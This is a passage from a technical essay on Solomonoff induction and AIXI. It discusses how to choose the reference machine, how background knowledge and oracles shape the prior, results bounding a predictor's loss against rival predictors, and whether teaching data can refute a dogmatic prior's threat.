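Eray Özkural, another participant in the 2011 discussion, proposed using the universe itself as the reference machine, for instance as the universal quantum computer that consumes the least energy. This machine would contain the laws of nature but no facts about particular things. Tom Everitt objected that physicists arrive at those laws by induction. If induction needs a reference machine and the machine comes from a physical theory, any doubt about the theory is also a doubt about the machine. The laws of physics also don't determine how a physical state is written as a string of bits, so someone has to choose an encoding, as in Müller's example of the box of gas.

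### A human brain as the reference machine

One proposal is to use a human brain as the reference machine, because people already know a great deal about the world. The person would sit in an empty room with an endless notebook. The program is a set of instructions in English, and the output is the sensory data that the person writes down. This machine is universal because someone who lived forever and followed instructions faithfully could carry out any computation by hand.

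On this machine, "the woman at the end of the street is a witch, and she did it" looks like a very simple hypothesis. The usual reply is that a program must produce the exact data. If the data are a video, the instructions must also specify what the witch did and how it looked in each frame. A physical model that gets most of the frames right needs fewer corrections, so it will usually get more weight. The brain also can't do much worse than a Python interpreter, because the instructions can begin with "run the following Python program".

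That reply is the invariance theorem with an English sentence as the translator, and it is a better defense for a predictor than for an agent. The sentence "Whoever opens this door will suffer forever" is a short program for a threat, and the matching promise is about as short. At five bits per letter, one extra letter in either sentence changes their relative odds by a factor of 32.

A brain also contains conclusions drawn from evidence, so using it as the reference machine risks counting that evidence twice. Suppose a person's experience favours one hypothesis over another by 16 to 1, starting from even odds. If the person's brain is the reference machine and the same experience then arrives as data, the odds become 256 to 1. To avoid this, designers would have to separate what the brain knew before the experience from what it learned from it, and nobody knows how to do that.

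### Putting knowledge in front of the data

Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to supply background knowledge y without building it into the reference machine. One is to put y before the data x, as if the predictor had already observed it. The other is to give y to the machine as extra input, so that each hypothesis needs only the bits required to describe it given y. They recommend the first for earlier observations and the second for a partial theory that one already believes.

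An image shows how much a prefix can help. Suppose the data repeat one image whose shortest program has about a million bits. Before any data, the limit on the predictor's total error is proportional to a million. After the predictor has seen the image once, the true hypothesis only has to say "repeat that", and the limit on all future error falls to a small constant. In general, after n bits of data x from a source μ, the limit on expected future error is

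```
(K(μ | x) + K(n)) · ln 2 + a constant
```

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest description of the source for a machine that also has x. If the future resembles the past, this length is small.

Rathmanner and Hutter think a prefix containing all of science would make the choice of machine nearly irrelevant. This is plausible for a machine fixed in advance, but someone who has read the prefix can still build a machine that makes any chosen prediction about what follows.

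They also consider the two methods nearly equivalent. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the methods can give very different predictions. Suppose the background is a record of n zeros. If the record is a prefix, the predictor treats the next bit as part of the same sequence, and the probability of a 1 approaches zero as n grows. If the record is extra input, the predictor treats the next bit as the start of a new sequence. Some short program ignores the record and prints a 1. If that program is ten bits long, the probability of a 1 is at least 1/1,024, even when the record contains a trillion zeros.

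Ebtekar and colleagues connect this to a difference in purpose. Restarting with the past as extra input limits the loss separately for each new episode, but the limit on the total loss grows with the number of episodes. Treating everything as one long sequence is better if only the total matters.

The choice is harder for AIXI because its history consists of actions, observations and rewards. An encyclopedia has no actions or rewards, so somebody has to invent them to use it as a prefix. If the agent reads a million characters with a reward of 0 for each, it also learns that rewards are usually 0. Supplying the encyclopedia as extra input avoids these invented rewards.

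### Why experience cannot supply the first assumption

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that an informed machine's assumptions can't ultimately come from seeing which assumptions worked before, though that is an obvious way to find such a machine. They start with a version of the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern the limits of learning without assumptions.

Suppose an unknown function assigns one of the numbers 0 to 18 to each of the numbers 0 to 18. A learner sees that it assigns 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess what it assigns to 0. Most people would say 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. One of them, with arithmetic that wraps around after 18, is

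```
f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)
```

It fits all three observations and maps 0 to 9. A learner that considers all the functions equally probable learns nothing from the data about the value at 0.

The argument also applies to learning which assumptions work. Suppose each problem consists of two yes-or-no questions, so it has four possible sets of answers, and every answer in the first two problems was "yes". Four series of three problems fit these answers, one for each possible set of answers to the third problem. If all series are equally probable, an assumption's past success is no evidence that it will work on the next problem. This is the earlier argument with the whole series of problems treated as one large function.

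Evolution has the same problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. A creature survives a day if its function correctly answers that day's question. If every function is equally common in the first generation, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if some functions were more common from the start. In nature some probably were, because simple molecular arrangements form more easily than complicated ones.

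Demski is therefore right to describe learning as a search for a better prior, but that search has to start from a prior that no data support.

### Information vantage points

Ebtekar and colleagues want to justify that starting prior without claiming that it is simple in any absolute sense. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they compare a predictor only with methods that its user could have adopted. Doing worse than a program that happens to contain next year's sports results does not count against a predictor, because nobody can obtain that program today.

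They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, a compressed file is shorter, and a command that downloads the play is shorter still. For someone who knows the play by heart, "Text of Hamlet" is enough. Which pointers work depends on the person's information vantage point, meaning everything the person can consult.

The universal machine U here has two input tapes, one for the program and one for an oracle q that contains all the available background information. Unlike a reflective oracle, q stores data and need not answer questions about programs. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when coin flips fill the program tape and q is on the oracle tape. For an AI system with internet access, q could be a snapshot of the web. A short program can then fetch a Python interpreter or a trained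 language model from q instead of containing it.

A larger oracle isn't always more useful. Jorge Luis Borges described a library that contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book in it would have to be about as long as the book itself, unless the librarians gave some books special places.

### How much better a rival can do

The central theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor on any data x. The rival's code p may be infinitely long. The theorem limits the extra loss of M^q, again measured in bits, by the information that p contains about x and q does not:

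```
loss of M^q − loss of the rival  ≤  I(p : x) + a constant

I(p : x) = log₂ [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ]
```

Here M^(p,q) is the prior with p and q on the oracle tape. If adding p multiplies the probability of x by 1,000, p contains about ten bits of information about x. The constant depends only on U.

A program of fixed length can run the rival when p is on the oracle tape, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival assigns to x. Dividing both by M^q(x) and taking logarithms proves the limit.

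Older theorems bound the extra loss by the length of the rival's program, but this bound can be far too high. Suppose x records 1,000 coin flips and the rival's code contains 1,000 random bits. If those bits are the recorded flips, the rival loses almost nothing, M^q loses about 1,000 bits, and I(p : x) is about 1,000. If the bits are unrelated to the flips, the rival's program is just as long, but I(p : x) is close to zero and the rival has no real advantage.

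A second theorem shows that nobody can invent such an advantage. Suppose a method described in r bits generates a rival from q and random numbers. The chance that the rival's information about x exceeds r bits by more than ten bits plus a constant is less than 1 in 1,000. An engineer can pass on what she knows or can look up, but clever design doesn't create information about data she has no way of knowing.

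Neither theorem guarantees good predictions. If the world follows none of the patterns in q, M^q will do badly, and so will everything else its user could have tried. This seems to me the most defensible answer so far to why anyone should predict with a Solomonoff prior, though it assumes unlimited computing time.

### What remains a matter of agreement

If the oracle contains only finitely many bits followed by zeros, M^q is the ordinary Solomonoff prior of another universal machine that has those bits built in. The reference machine therefore has two parts, the oracle and the machine U that reads it, and U still has to be chosen. The oracle depends on what the user has access to, so two people with different libraries can have different priors without either being wrong.

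Ebtekar and colleagues propose to settle that choice by agreeing on a small machine U that serves as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. They suggest a machine that is accessible from physics and keeps the theorems' constants small. Anyone who prefers another language can store an interpreter for it in the oracle. A program in that language then needs only a pointer to the interpreter and a fixed instruction to use it.

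A poor choice of U matters little for prediction, since it makes a difference of only a constant number of bits. But the theorems hold for every universal machine of this kind, so they don't single out one U. One proposal was to start from an arbitrary machine, move to the machine it describes most briefly, and repeat. Its proposer soon saw that this fails, because one can build a machine that describes itself more briefly than any other, and the process stops there.

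The arrangement of the oracle is also partly a convention. If a program refers to documents by number, using the code that Ebtekar and colleagues give for whole numbers, the first document takes 1 bit and the millionth takes 39. Reordering the documents can change a document's weight by a factor of 2^38, or about 270 billion, without changing the information in the oracle. A search by content may give a shorter pointer, but then the search program's rules favour some documents over others.

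### From predicting to choosing

The theorem on rivals holds only for the logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving each outcome some probability. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that many tasks require a definite choice. When a predictor must name each bit and its loss is the number of mistakes, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which a predictor based on M^q is wrong every time. One of the two simplest rivals, "always 0" and "always 1", is right at least half the time on that sequence. The rivals' programs contain almost no information about the sequence, so the theorem's limit does not hold for this loss.

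The sequence is artificial because constructing it requires computing M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues speculate that a similar theorem may hold for other kinds of loss if the limit also counts information about such incomputable sequences, but they leave this to future work.

Agents pose a further difficulty because their actions affect the data. The theorem compares two predictors on the same x, but policies that act differently will lead to different observations. Background information could still help AIXI in practice, and the dogmatic prior is a good test of how much it helps.

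### Which background data can refute a threat

A dogmatic machine gives most of each environment's weight to a twin that withholds all reward once the agent departs from a policy π. Adding an oracle to such a machine doesn't change this division. A good library may shorten the true environment's program by thousands of bits, but it shortens the twin's program by the same amount, because the twin can use it too. With ε = 0.001, the odds remain 999 to 1 in favor of the twin. The theorem on rivals still holds on this machine, where the twin adds only about ten bits to the constant.

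Data in the agent's own history can change the odds, but it has to be the right kind of data:

| Background data | Effect on the odds of the twins |
|---|---|
| Any record in which the agent follows π | None |
| Films of others who depart from π and do well | None |
| The agent departs from π and gets no reward for a while | They rise |
| The agent departs from π and later gets any reward | They fall to zero |

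A record gathered entirely under π can't refute the threat, however long it is, because the twins and the originals agree about it.

More surprisingly, films of other people doing well would refute only a threat that applied to everybody, not one that applied to AIXI alone. In the hierarchical construction, each record of an agent counts as a separate life seen from the inside, so a rewarded deviation is evidence against the threat. AIXI has only one life, and it receives a film as an observation. The twins punish AIXI's own deviations, so they are compatible with films of any number of people doing well.

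A deviation that brings no reward makes the twins more likely. If the originals give a reward half the time, each cycle without one doubles the odds of the twins. A demonstration that brings a reward only after a delay could therefore make the threat more credible before refuting it.

The useful data are rewards that follow AIXI's own deviations from π, but a dogmatic AIXI avoids deviating. Someone else could choose its first few actions, since AIXI conditions on the actions in its history regardless of who chose them. With two possible actions, the chance that ten random choices all agree with π is only 1 in 1,024. If a reward follows the first deviation, it rules out every twin at once, and AIXI's beliefs become exactly what they would have been on the ordinary machine.

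A teacher who controls only the rewards can also succeed, by withholding them while AIXI follows π. AIXI follows π only as long as it expects some reward from it. Suppose AIXI estimates the chance of a reward as 1/(n + 2) after n cycles without one (Laplace's rule of succession), and a deviation is worth 1/2 under the originals. With ε = 0.001, a deviation is then worth 0.0005, and AIXI tries one after about 2,000 cycles without reward. The teacher rewards the deviation, which removes the threat.

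### Whether a curriculum can make up for a poor machine

In a list of open problems about AIXI, Cole Wyeth asks whether some universal machines are better than others for agents, or whether a decent "curriculum" can overcome the initial differences between them. The lessons that remove the dogmatic threat are such a curriculum, and they show that one can work for a particular machine.

No fixed curriculum works for every machine. If the lessons last k cycles, anyone who knows k can build a machine whose twins punish deviations from π only after cycle k. The twins and the originals then give any such lessons the same probability, so the odds on the threat are unchanged when the lessons end. If ε is small enough, AIXI follows π from cycle k + 1 onward.

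This answers Wyeth's question for machines designed to defeat a curriculum, though it remains open for ordinary programming languages. A varied curriculum might expose most of the harmful biases in these languages, if there are any, because they were not designed around the lessons. But a teacher who doesn't know which actions the language biases the agent against has to try many, and some may be dangerous.

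Wyeth also asks when a short sequence of observations brings one machine's beliefs close to another's. A simple argument gives a lower limit on its length. Every universal machine can print n bits by copying them from its program, so it gives any n-bit sequence a probability of at least 2^(−n), apart from a constant factor. Seeing those bits can therefore multiply a hypothesis's weight by at most about 2^n. A hypothesis that starts with a weight of 2^(−800) needs roughly 800 bits of data before it can dominate.

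In one respect, a sequence of about that length is enough. Suppose a predictor on binary lambda calculus first reads the text of the 829-bit BF interpreter, and that this text can't be compressed much. Later hypotheses can refer back to the text, as they could to the image, so a BF program needs a short pointer instead of 829 extra bits. Reading about a hundred bytes therefore gives the predictor much of the benefit of a BF machine.

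But the pointer still has a length. If it is ten bits long, the predictor gives any continuation at least 1/1,024 of the probability that BF's prior gives it. That is close enough for prediction, but the same guarantee holds for the dogmatic machine relative to an ordinary one.

Wyeth also asks whether a learner in a world too complex to learn completely will predict the simple parts well, such as a video game running inside that world, and whether it will find the large-scale structure and treat the complicated details as noise. He asks too whether the answers are the same for Hutter's mixture of interactive environments. A curriculum of simplified lessons depends on these answers, because the teacher wants the agent to keep using the lessons once the details return.

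For an agent, the histories the teacher uses to compare the machines also matter. The dogmatic machine and the ordinary one differ only in what they predict after the agent deviates from π, so a teacher who tests them only on histories that follow π cannot find out whether the curriculum has worked.
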